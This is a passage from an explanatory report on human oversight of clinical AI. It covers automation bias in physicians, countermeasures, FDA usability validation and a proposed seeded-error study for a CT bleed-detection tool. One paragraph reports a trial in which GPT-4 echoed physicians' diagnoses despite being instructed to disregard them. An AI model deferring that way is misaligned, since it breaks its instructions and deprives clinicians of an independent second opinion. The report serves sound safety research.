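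A plant alarm on a measured limit works differently, because its sensor is independent of the control software. Pressure also usually passes through lower values before it becomes dangerous, so engineers can set the limit low enough to give operators time to respond. A sensor can stick or drift, but a technician can test it against a known pressure. When the CT tool misses a bleed, however, its score may be nowhere near the threshold. For these errors, the hospital has to rely on measures that don't depend on the score, such as the radiologist's own search of every scan, the audit and the 45-minute rule.

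## Designing against over-reliance on AI outputs

When the CT tool confidently misses a bleed, the patient depends on the radiologist still searching unflagged scans carefully. Psychologists have studied this kind of vigilance for decades. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments, describes two overlapping problems. Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than the situation requires, and it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (commission errors) or to miss something because the machine did not point it out (omission errors).

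A radiologist makes a commission error by reporting a bleed because an AI tool flagged a calcium deposit, and doctors might then withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needs it. Overlooking a real bleed on a scan the tool did not flag is an omission error. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as reassurance, and argues that the danger grows as clinicians trust a system more.

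Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and they concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They argue that both problems depend on attention.

### Recent trials with clinicians

In mid-2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,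 compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases may have been about twice as large. But some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than believing bad advice, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two effects.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Comparing the two answers allowed the researchers to separate helpful changes from harmful ones. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose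 from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, the results complicate the earlier finding that sources make people less likely to accept wrong answers, because a source offers little protection if it appears to confirm the mistake.

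Agreement with a wrong output does not prove over-reliance. In a trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so a provider could easily mistake the 78% agreement rate for a rate of automation bias. Pathologists changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only the other 12 cases, whereas they corrected 477 of their wrong diagnoses when using the AI.

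Omission errors have received less direct study. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors searched video from a swallowed camera for damage to the bowel. They missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with AI and 211 without it, but their own search found no lesion that the AI had not flagged. The AI missed at most 18 lesions, so this is weak evidence that doctors generally miss what the AI misses. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers went along with 70% of the AI's misses and 76% of its false alarms. These figures are rough, because the shares of false alarms that readers followed and rejected add up to more than 100%.

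Other radiologists did catch fractures that the AI missed. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined 86 instances where at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI about X-rays of children with brittle bones. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 where the AI missed a fracture. This analysis leaves out any AI misses that most of the radiologists accepted.

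The best-known earlier experiment is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, and a simulated AI suggested a score for how suspicious each one looked. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the AI was simulated and made many errors, these figures don't predict performance with a real product, but they show that experience reduces the problem without removing it.

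People can also rely on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one standard measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet its assistance did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. A provider that makes users more sceptical of every output could worsen this under-reliance.

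### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on ...". This applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, such as the CT tool. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias.

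Laux and Ruschemeier first object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and whether people are accountable for the outcome, most of which the deployer controls. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the two articles together and expect deployers to address the causes they control.

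They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*, and a notice that changes nobody's behaviour would not make oversight effective. The argument is sound, but the word "aware" still doesn't fit some good measures well. For example, giving radiologists more time per scan may reduce automation bias without making them more aware of it.

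Enforcement would be difficult too. Awareness is a mental state, and accepting one wrong output doesn't prove bias, since the radiologist might have made the same mistake alone. An authority would need to examine many decisions and have a reliable record of which were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and look for suspiciously fast decisions in the logs.

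People may not know when an AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. This suggests they noticed the AI changing their minds but could not reliably tell whether their answers had improved.

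An awareness duty could also lead providers worried about legal liability to cast doubt on every output, and overseers might then reject correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They suggest that the best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement, but expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias is a partial step toward such testing.

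The rates at which overseers accept wrong outputs and reject right ones are a better design target than awareness, because the provider can measure both rates and see whether a design change lowers them.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The table lists several ways designers can reduce over-reliance, where each comes from, and what drawbacks it might have for the hospital that uses the CT tool.

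| Measure | Origin | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists record their own finding first | Research on AI and decision-making; radiologists' independent double reading is a forerunner | About 4 hours a week, at 15 seconds for each of 1,000 scans |
| The tool shows its output only on request | AI research | No help with scans for which nobody asks |
| A forcing function delays or blocks acceptance | Equipment design, later adapted to AI | 1.5 hours a week for a 30-second delay on each of 180 flags |
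| A cue marks doubtful outputs | AI research | 7.5 hours a week to check 150 marks |
| Radiologists practise on known AI errors | Aviation and process control | 2 hours per radiologist for 40 scans, and more after a major update |
| Some shifts run without the tool | Research on cockpit automation | With one shift in ten, about 9 correctly flagged bleeds a week lose their priority |
| Rotation and workload limits | Airport security and industrial practice | More staff at busy times |

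Recording one's own judgement first should make it harder for the AI to steer a person's thinking. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this order with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who wrote down their own assessment before seeing the AI's had a final score of 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's first. The difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, and its average score was higher than the physicians' own 75%. The trial therefore provides little evidence on how well either order protects people when the AI is wrong.

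Unexpectedly, the AI also deferred to the physicians. When it received a physician's answers along with the case, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, even though it had been instructed to disregard those answers. The figure was 3% when the AI answered first. A provider that wants two independent opinions should generate the AI's answer before showing the model the person's, then reveal both.

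The provider also has to decide what the person should record. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they categorised the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Recording "no bleed" may therefore be less useful than recording "no bleed, no further scan needed". In the CT example, a scan's position in the queue reveals the tool's result, so this measure offers the least protection against missed bleeds.

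Showing AI outputs only on request lets people think for themselves first and keeps irrelevant advice off the screen. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had to choose to consult ChatGPT, and its errors still lowered their scores. Rajpurkar has proposed showing AI assistance only when clinicians are unsure, because his team found that they benefited most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident. However, a radiologist who is confidently wrong would then never see the AI's correct flag.

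A forcing function makes a person do something before the next step becomes possible. For example, a car won't shift out of park until the driver presses the brake. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people making decisions about food with AI advice. Depending on the version, participants had to decide before seeing the advice, ask for it, or wait for it. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

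For an agent that pays invoices, a useful forcing function would make the overseer enter the last four digits of the new account number that the supplier reads out over the phone. A box labelled "I have checked this" would be quicker, but people can tick it without checking. Even a good forcing function loses its effect if it appears too often, so the provider should keep it for the few decisions where a wrong approval would do serious harm.

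A cue can direct users' attention to particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained to use AI. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three other language models produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

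The trial can't show which part of the display helped. Its planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect, because the researchers had inserted them into one model's advice. Fang and colleagues found that models often share naturally occurring errors, and a green light on one of these could mislead the physician further.

Training works better when it includes the system's failures. Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that engineering students who experienced failures of an automated aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told it could fail. This reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's more general conclusion. Pilots likewise practise failures in simulators. For the CT tool, the practice set should include missed bleeds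 as well as false flags. A sales demonstration in which every flag is correct could increase complacency, much as the ten correct suggestions did in the mammography study.

The last two measures deal with attention more directly. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that researchers have long known complacency declines when operators occasionally do the task by hand. A hospital could turn off the CT tool for one shift in ten. Patients whose bleeds it would have flagged would wait longer during those shifts, though the 45-minute rule would still apply. The shifts would also give the hospital the independent readings it needs to measure the tool's misses.

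Airports routinely rotate security screeners. EU rules normally limit them to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work or rest. Radiologists can't follow the same timetable, but a hospital can limit how many scans one person reads in an hour. At three minutes a scan, the limit would be 20. The AI tool's provider can't enforce this limit, but it can state in its instructions how fast radiologists read scans when it tested the tool, and alert senior radiologists when the actual speed is higher. A manager who buys the tool to get through more scans per radiologist will have a reason to ignore the instructions and the alerts.

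### The dispute over human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that such measures do not address the basic problem. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies require people to do things that evidence suggests they cannot, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. They also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of fixing or abandoning the system. The overseer may then take the blame for failures that nobody could have prevented.

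Green wants to move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that merely including a person in the process is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. It gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set grades in 2020. An external group advised on the algorithm but had no power to change it. EDPS suggests that deployers treat a system as though it were making the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. It still recommends ways to improve human oversight.

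Others think people can oversee AI if the job is designed well. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight often fails and can create an illusion of control, but see this as a reason to plan the roles, tools and organisation together. Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and others that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job well. To sustain that motivation, they recommend work that is stimulating, has tolerable demands, and lets people develop and use their skills. Their workshops did not measure whether such work helps people catch more errors.

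A comparison of two trials of GPT-4 provides somewhat better evidence. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that 50 physicians scored 76% with access to the model and 74% without it, but the difference could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues later used the same cases and scoring system with a version of GPT-4 that set out where the physician and the AI disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Their physicians improved by about 7 to 10 points. The design may explain the larger gain, but these physicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% were using it for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

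*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also reports a favourable result. A second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the AI's threshold was badly chosen, so it raised more false alarms than colleagues did. The second radiologists' oversight did not fully compensate for this, and final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI compared with 85.0% with a colleague.

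Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people and AI working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the stronger of the two alone. Results were worse for making decisions than for creating content such as text. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better. A newer pooled analysis by Wang and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), finds that clinicians using language models outperform clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the results vary widely and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

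These averages give Green some support, but Article 14 concerns a different question. Gaube and colleagues distinguish outperforming both the person and the AI from the more modest aim of catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer corrects 30 of these but also wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 right ones, which adds 38 errors. The total rises from 50 to 58, even though the overseer caught most of the AI's mistakes. But if the 30 corrected errors would have killed someone and the 38 new ones each caused a few minutes' delay, the oversight is still well worth having.

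Green is right that legally requiring an overseer doesn't show that the overseer will help. But the experiments don't support the broader conclusion that overseers can't do the job, because people sometimes catch AI errors well, particularly when they have skills or information that the AI lacks. For example, a radiologist may know that the patient fell down the stairs an hour ago. An overseer who sees only what the AI sees, and is less accurate on the same cases, has much less to contribute. Both sides of the dispute therefore have reason to ask the provider for measurements of how well people oversee a particular system in a particular job.

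### When an easy interface encourages acceptance

The older usability standards are weak on over-reliance because they mainly help people operate equipment correctly, whereas the overseer of an AI system often has to judge whether its proposed answer is right. IEC 62366-1 includes efficiency and user satisfaction in its definition of usability, and an interface can achieve both by making the AI's answers easy to accept.

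If a radiologist can accept an AI tool's flag with one click but must choose a reason from a menu to dismiss it, the design favours agreement on a busy night. The menu gives the provider useful data, and users may still rate the tool as quick and pleasant. A tool that drafts whole reports creates the same pressure if signing takes a second and rewriting takes five minutes. Neither design causes the kind of slip that usability testers normally look for.

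Satisfaction ratings won't reveal the problem either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of physicians in both groups enjoyed the tool and said it increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Yet among those who had answered alone first, in 8% of cases scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they used the AI. The forcing functions in Buçinca's experiment led to better decisions but worse ratings. A usability team would remove them if it treated every complaint about delay as a defect.

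*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify, so making the whole interface harder to use is no solution. The provider should make checking as easy as possible and agreeing no easier than disagreeing. For the CT tool, that could mean opening the earlier scan automatically beside the new one, and making the "accept" and "dismiss" buttons the same size, with the same number of clicks for each. For the draft report, the software could leave the main conclusion blank for the radiologist to write. Writing it would take perhaps 20 seconds a scan, or more than five hours a week at this hospital, and an ordinary efficiency test would count all of that time as a loss.

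## Testing whether people can oversee the system

The provider has to watch radiologists work with the CT tool to find out whether they catch its mistakes. Makers of medical devices already test their products with users at two stages. They do formative evaluation during development, to find problems while the design can still change, and summative evaluation on the final design, to show that people can use it safely. IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to plan both, and the FDA recommends much the same.

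Engineers developed these tests mainly to find faults in an interface. A provider also needs to know how often overseers notice a wrong output, but these tests usually involve too few people to measure that.

### Formative evaluation

A formative test can be small and informal. In a cognitive walk-through, a radiologist works through a task on a prototype and explains what each screen seems to mean. In simulated use, the radiologist works alone while the developers watch. Slides published by the US National Academies recommend testing 5 to 8 people from each user group, which usually reveals more than 80% of usability defects.

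Suppose five radiologists look at a draft screen for the CT tool that reads "about 3 in 10 scans like this show a bleed". If two of them think this means that blood covers three-tenths of the image, the provider should change the wording and doesn't need statistics to decide that. The FDA warns against using results from formative tests like this one to estimate how common a problem will be, because participants may be unusually careful and the prototype may differ from the product.

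The prototype should also make mistakes. If every flag in an early test is correct, the provider learns how people use the tool when it works, but not how they oversee it.

### The final test

The FDA calls the summative test "human factors validation testing" and sets four requirements for it. The participants must represent the real users, they must perform every critical task, the interface must be final, and the test conditions must be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use.

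Participants should get the same training as customers and then wait at least an hour, and sometimes days, before the test, because people forget what they have learned. The manufacturer normally may not use its own employees as participants. Participants also may not think aloud during the test, because that changes how they work. With the CT tool, for example, a radiologist who has to describe each step to an observer will probably search an unflagged scan more carefully than one who is alone at 3 a.m.

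The manufacturer defines success for each task in advance. During the test, staff record use errors and close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers in time to prevent harm. They then interview the participant about each one to find its root cause. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line that is still connected to the patient, and the observers cannot tell why. In the interviews, the three say that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no mistake say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, tests it again and sees no more errors.

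In another FDA example, which is closer to AI oversight, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because its earlier warnings were false. The first remedy the FDA lists is to reduce the false alarms. So if a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the investigator should check whether the previous few flags were correct, as well as whether this one was easy to see.

If the test reveals a serious problem, the FDA does not accept a promise of better instructions or more training unless new data show that they work.

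Interviews help less with missed bleeds, because the radiologist doesn't know about them. After the session, the investigator can show the radiologist the scan again with the bleed marked, and check how long the relevant images were on the screen. Half a second suggests that the radiologist barely looked, while ten seconds suggests that they looked but did not recognise the bleed.

### The 2026 changes to the FDA's guidance

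These rules come from the 2016 version of the guidance, which the FDA revised in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and deleted a template for reports. The expectations for validation testing did not fundamentally change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). The 2016 minimum of 15 participants from each distinct user group should therefore still apply. Regulators elsewhere that rely on IEC 62366 do not specify a number, according to *What is an appropriate sample size?*

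Users belong to distinct groups if they do different tasks or differ in ways that affect how they use the device. The CT tool probably has two groups, qualified radiologists and trainees who work alone at night, so its provider would need to test at least 30 people.

A companion guidance from May 2026 covers how much of this work a manufacturer has to send to the FDA, as staff explained in the public briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Only the highest of three submission categories calls for a full report with validation data, but the category does not affect how the manufacturer should test the device. In one of the FDA's examples, a company that improves its lesion-detection algorithm without changing the interface does not have to submit new test data. The new algorithm may still make different errors for users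 to catch.

### What 15 people can show

The FDA's minimum draws on a study by Laura Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people used the same software. Faulkner took repeated samples from this group to see what share of the known problems each sample would have found. Samples of five people found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

Testing with 15 people is enough to find most faults that affect many users. If a confusing button causes one user in five to make a mistake, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. If the button affects one user in twenty, the chance is 54%.

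A test of this size says much less about how *often* people fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of this result is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
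| 299 | 1% |

A provider whose 15 trainees all caught a missed bleed could not rule out that nearly one trainee in five would overlook it.

The formula requires independent trials. If 15 people each read 20 scans, the 300 readings are not independent, because a careful reader tends to be careful every time. With a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between one person's readings, they contain about as much information as 103 independent readings.

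The FDA describes validation testing as mainly qualitative and does not expect it to measure error rates. The test is meant to find which part of the interface caused an error and whether a redesign could prevent it. The final test should show no potentially serious errors that a better design could eliminate or reduce.

That standard is hard to apply to an overseer. A pump manufacturer can reasonably hope that all 15 nurses will set the right dose. But if 30 radiologists read scans on which the CT tool missed a bleed, some will almost certainly miss bleeds too, and the provider could call all these misses unavoidable. The FDA does accept some remaining errors, such as those of users who know they should disinfect a finger before pricking it but choose not to. So the provider still needs the comparison with unaided reading described earlier.

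### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that pays more attention to how people interpret an output. Its appendix on usability, written mainly for devices that do not need a full validation report, covers whether users can "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" from the device. The FDA reasons that users often cannot check a complex model's recommendation for themselves, which makes misinterpretation more likely. It considers the problem worse when users have little training in reading model outputs, when they must act urgently, or when updates change the model. Users of the CT tool must act urgently and updates change its model, and trainees who use it may have little training in reading its outputs.

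Under the draft, a manufacturer that relies on information to control a risk should show that users can find the information and apply it in real clinical decisions. One suggested method is a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. Asking people what an output means is not enough, because a trainee could explain that "no flag" does not mean "clear" and still scroll too quickly through the next unflagged scan.

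*FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) says that the draft also covers over-reliance and under-reliance, and that in some cases a manufacturer might have to compare people using the AI with people using a similar device without it. A test with 15 people and no baseline leaves out this comparison.

Another appendix covers studies of the device's own accuracy, but much of its advice also applies to studies of overseers. Manufacturers should set the criteria for success in advance, justify the sample size, keep the test data away from the developers, and judge the result by its range of uncertainty instead of a single estimate. The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images. If two skin-disease apps use the same model, the one that rejects more images may look more accurate, because those images may be the difficult ones. A study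 of the CT tool should therefore include some scans marked "not analysed" and record what the radiologists do with them.

The guidance is still a draft. On 1 October 2026, the FDA made finishing it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA also plans to draft advice on generative AI that year.

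### Testing whole crews in a simulator

Medical usability tests usually involve one user at a time, but nuclear engineers test a whole crew, in what the NRC calls integrated system validation. Trained operators run a simulated plant from a full copy of the control room, with the real procedures, alarms and staffing. The scenarios include routine operation, failed instruments and accidents. Evaluators record whether the plant stayed within its safety limits and whether the crew completed the important actions in time. They also measure the operators' workload and understanding of the situation. The designers decide beforehand which measures the design must pass, and they have to resolve any failure on those measures before they can treat the design as validated.

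Testing a team together can reveal problems between people. Suppose the CT tool's server fails during a simulated night shift, with three flagged scans in the queue. A trainee tested alone might read the new status message correctly and carry on. A team test might show that the trainee expects the second radiologist on call to take half the queue, while that radiologist is waiting to be asked.

Statistics from crew tests need even more caution, because a crew of four people counts as one trial. If eight crews all handle an accident correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%. Nuclear evaluators compensate by using many demanding scenarios, requiring safety margins, and checking whether several measures support the same conclusion.

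An AI provider also cannot simulate the mistakes its model will make on future patients the way a plant simulator can reproduce a pipe break. The best substitute is a library of real scans that the model got wrong.

### A seeded-error study for the CT tool

The provider can use that library for a seeded-error study, in which researchers place known wrong outputs among ordinary ones and check whether overseers catch them. The main question for the CT tool is how often radiologists find the bleeds it misses, and whether they would find more without it.

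**Participants.** The provider recruits 15 radiologists and 15 trainees from several hospitals. They get the normal training and instructions, including the tool's published accuracy. The researchers tell them that the tool makes mistakes but not how many the test contains.

To provide a baseline, each person reads 240 scans without the tool and a different 240 with it. Half the people start with the tool. The researchers prepare six sets of scans, and five people read each set with the tool and five without, so differences between the sets cancel out.

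**Case mix.** In the test sets, the tool flags its usual share of cases, and half of the flags are false, as in normal use. Changing either proportion could affect how people respond. Only missed bleeds are much more common than usual.

| Scans in a set of 240 | In the test | At the hospital's normal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed, flagged | 22 | About 22 |
| No bleed, flagged | 22 | About 22 |
| Bleed, not flagged | 12 | 2 or 3 |
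| No bleed, not flagged | 184 | About 194 |

The test should use bleeds that the tool actually missed. If the researchers instead removed the flags from correctly flagged scans, the test would include obvious bleeds that the tool would never miss, and the radiologists would look better than they are. Six sets need 72 missed bleeds, which is about how many the tool misses in seven weeks of the hospital's scans. Experts who cannot see the tool's results have to read all 7,200 scans from those weeks to find them.

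Participants read scans in a dim room, with phone calls and other scans waiting. Each person also has to deal with a fault that makes the tool flag nearly everything. This exercise has to come last and happen only once, because it would make people suspicious of the tool.

**Measures and pass criteria.** The provider might commit to these before the study:

| Measure | Readings or trials | Criterion |
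|---|---|---|
| Finding bleeds the tool missed | 360 with the tool, 360 without | The tool lowers the share found by less than 10 percentage points |
| Acting on correct flags | 660 with the tool | More than 90% |
| Reporting a bleed on a healthy scan that the tool flagged | 660 with the tool, 660 without | The tool raises the share by less than 5 percentage points |
| Stopping the faulty tool | 30 | Everyone succeeds without help |

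For the first three measures, the whole 95% range of uncertainty has to meet the criterion. Suppose radiologists find 80% of the missed bleeds without the tool. With 360 readings in each condition, the difference between conditions is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so the design passes only if the measured drop is 4 points or less. The actual range would be somewhat wider, because readings by the same person and of the same scan are correlated.

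The tool misses about 520 bleeds a year at this hospital, so finding 10 percentage points fewer of them, the most the limit allows, would leave about 52 more patients with an undetected bleed. Testing against half that limit would take about four times as many readings. The provider and its clinical advisers have to weigh the additional patients with missed bleeds against those who get treatment sooner because of the tool's flags. They should do so before seeing the results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

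### Rare errors and alert readers

On average, 1 in every 100 scans a radiologist reads contains a bleed that the tool missed. At that rate, collecting 360 readings of missed bleeds would take 36,000 readings in each condition, or 1,800 hours. The seeded sets reduce this to 360 hours by making missed bleeds five times as common, so that they appear in 1 of every 16 unflagged scans instead of 1 in 82.

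People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among breast radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single test, they missed 12%.

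David Gur and colleagues (2003) did not find the effect. They varied how common abnormalities were in sets of chest images, from 2% to 28%, and accuracy did not change significantly. But they measured how well readers separated normal from abnormal images. Rarity may mainly make people less willing to report what they see, which that measure could miss. Their readers also knew they were in a laboratory, which may have kept them alert however rare abnormalities were.

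The same pattern appears when people monitor machines. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) found that people became worse at noticing a system's failures as the system became more reliable.

The detection rates in the CT study will therefore probably be too high. The comparison between reading with and without the tool is more reliable, because bleeds are equally common in both conditions. But it may still understate over-reliance, since radiologists have less reason to trust a tool that misses five times as many bleeds as usual.

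To reduce this problem, the provider could leave missed bleeds out of the first 100 scans so that participants have time to build trust in the system, then check separately whether each person catches the first one. That result is more realistic, but with only 30 readings its uncertainty is about 14 percentage points either way. The provider could also give half the participants sets with fewer missed bleeds. If that group finds a smaller share of them, people would probably find an even smaller share at the hospital's normal rate.

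The most realistic option is to seed errors in real work, as Evans and colleagues did. Airports routinely use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. During a pilot at a hospital, the software could add five old scans a week to the queue, each with a bleed that the tool had missed. Reading them would take 15 minutes a week and produce 260 readings in a year, enough to estimate the share of these bleeds that radiologists find to within about 5 percentage points. The radiologists would have to agree to this in advance, and the software would have to reveal each seeded scan as soon as the radiologist reported it, to prevent a false emergency call. The hospital would still need some shifts without the tool to provide a baseline.

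### Checklists or experiments

An inspector could ask for much less than a seeded-error study. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe possible tests for Article 14, ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed its errors and overrode them correctly.

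Checklists are cheap and familiar to auditors, but an overseer can meet every item and still miss most errors. Langer and colleagues add that no list could be complete, because it could always specify more about the overseer's skills, hours and working conditions. Experiments provide actual evidence, but they require money and people trained in psychology or user research. Their results may not apply in another setting, and it is unclear how often a provider should repeat the experiments. Some failures are also hard to score. Experts can usually establish whether a scan shows a bleed, but they may disagree about whether a hiring decision was fair.

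Without an agreed standard, a provider could claim after the fact that almost any form of oversight was the best one possible. Langer and colleagues expect this uncertainty to be hardest on small companies, which often cannot afford a compliance department.

Existing proposals tend to rely on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks. It classifies each check as either an empirical test or a control, which is a safeguard or procedure that an assessor confirms. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. One of these controls is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which an assessor can hardly establish without watching them do it.

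Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result without showing whether people catch the system's errors. The CT tool would pass because it has a stop button and trained users, and nobody would find out whether radiologists catch the findings it misses. It would be better to choose the type of evidence based on the question and the possible harm.

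| Question about the CT tool | Evidence | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
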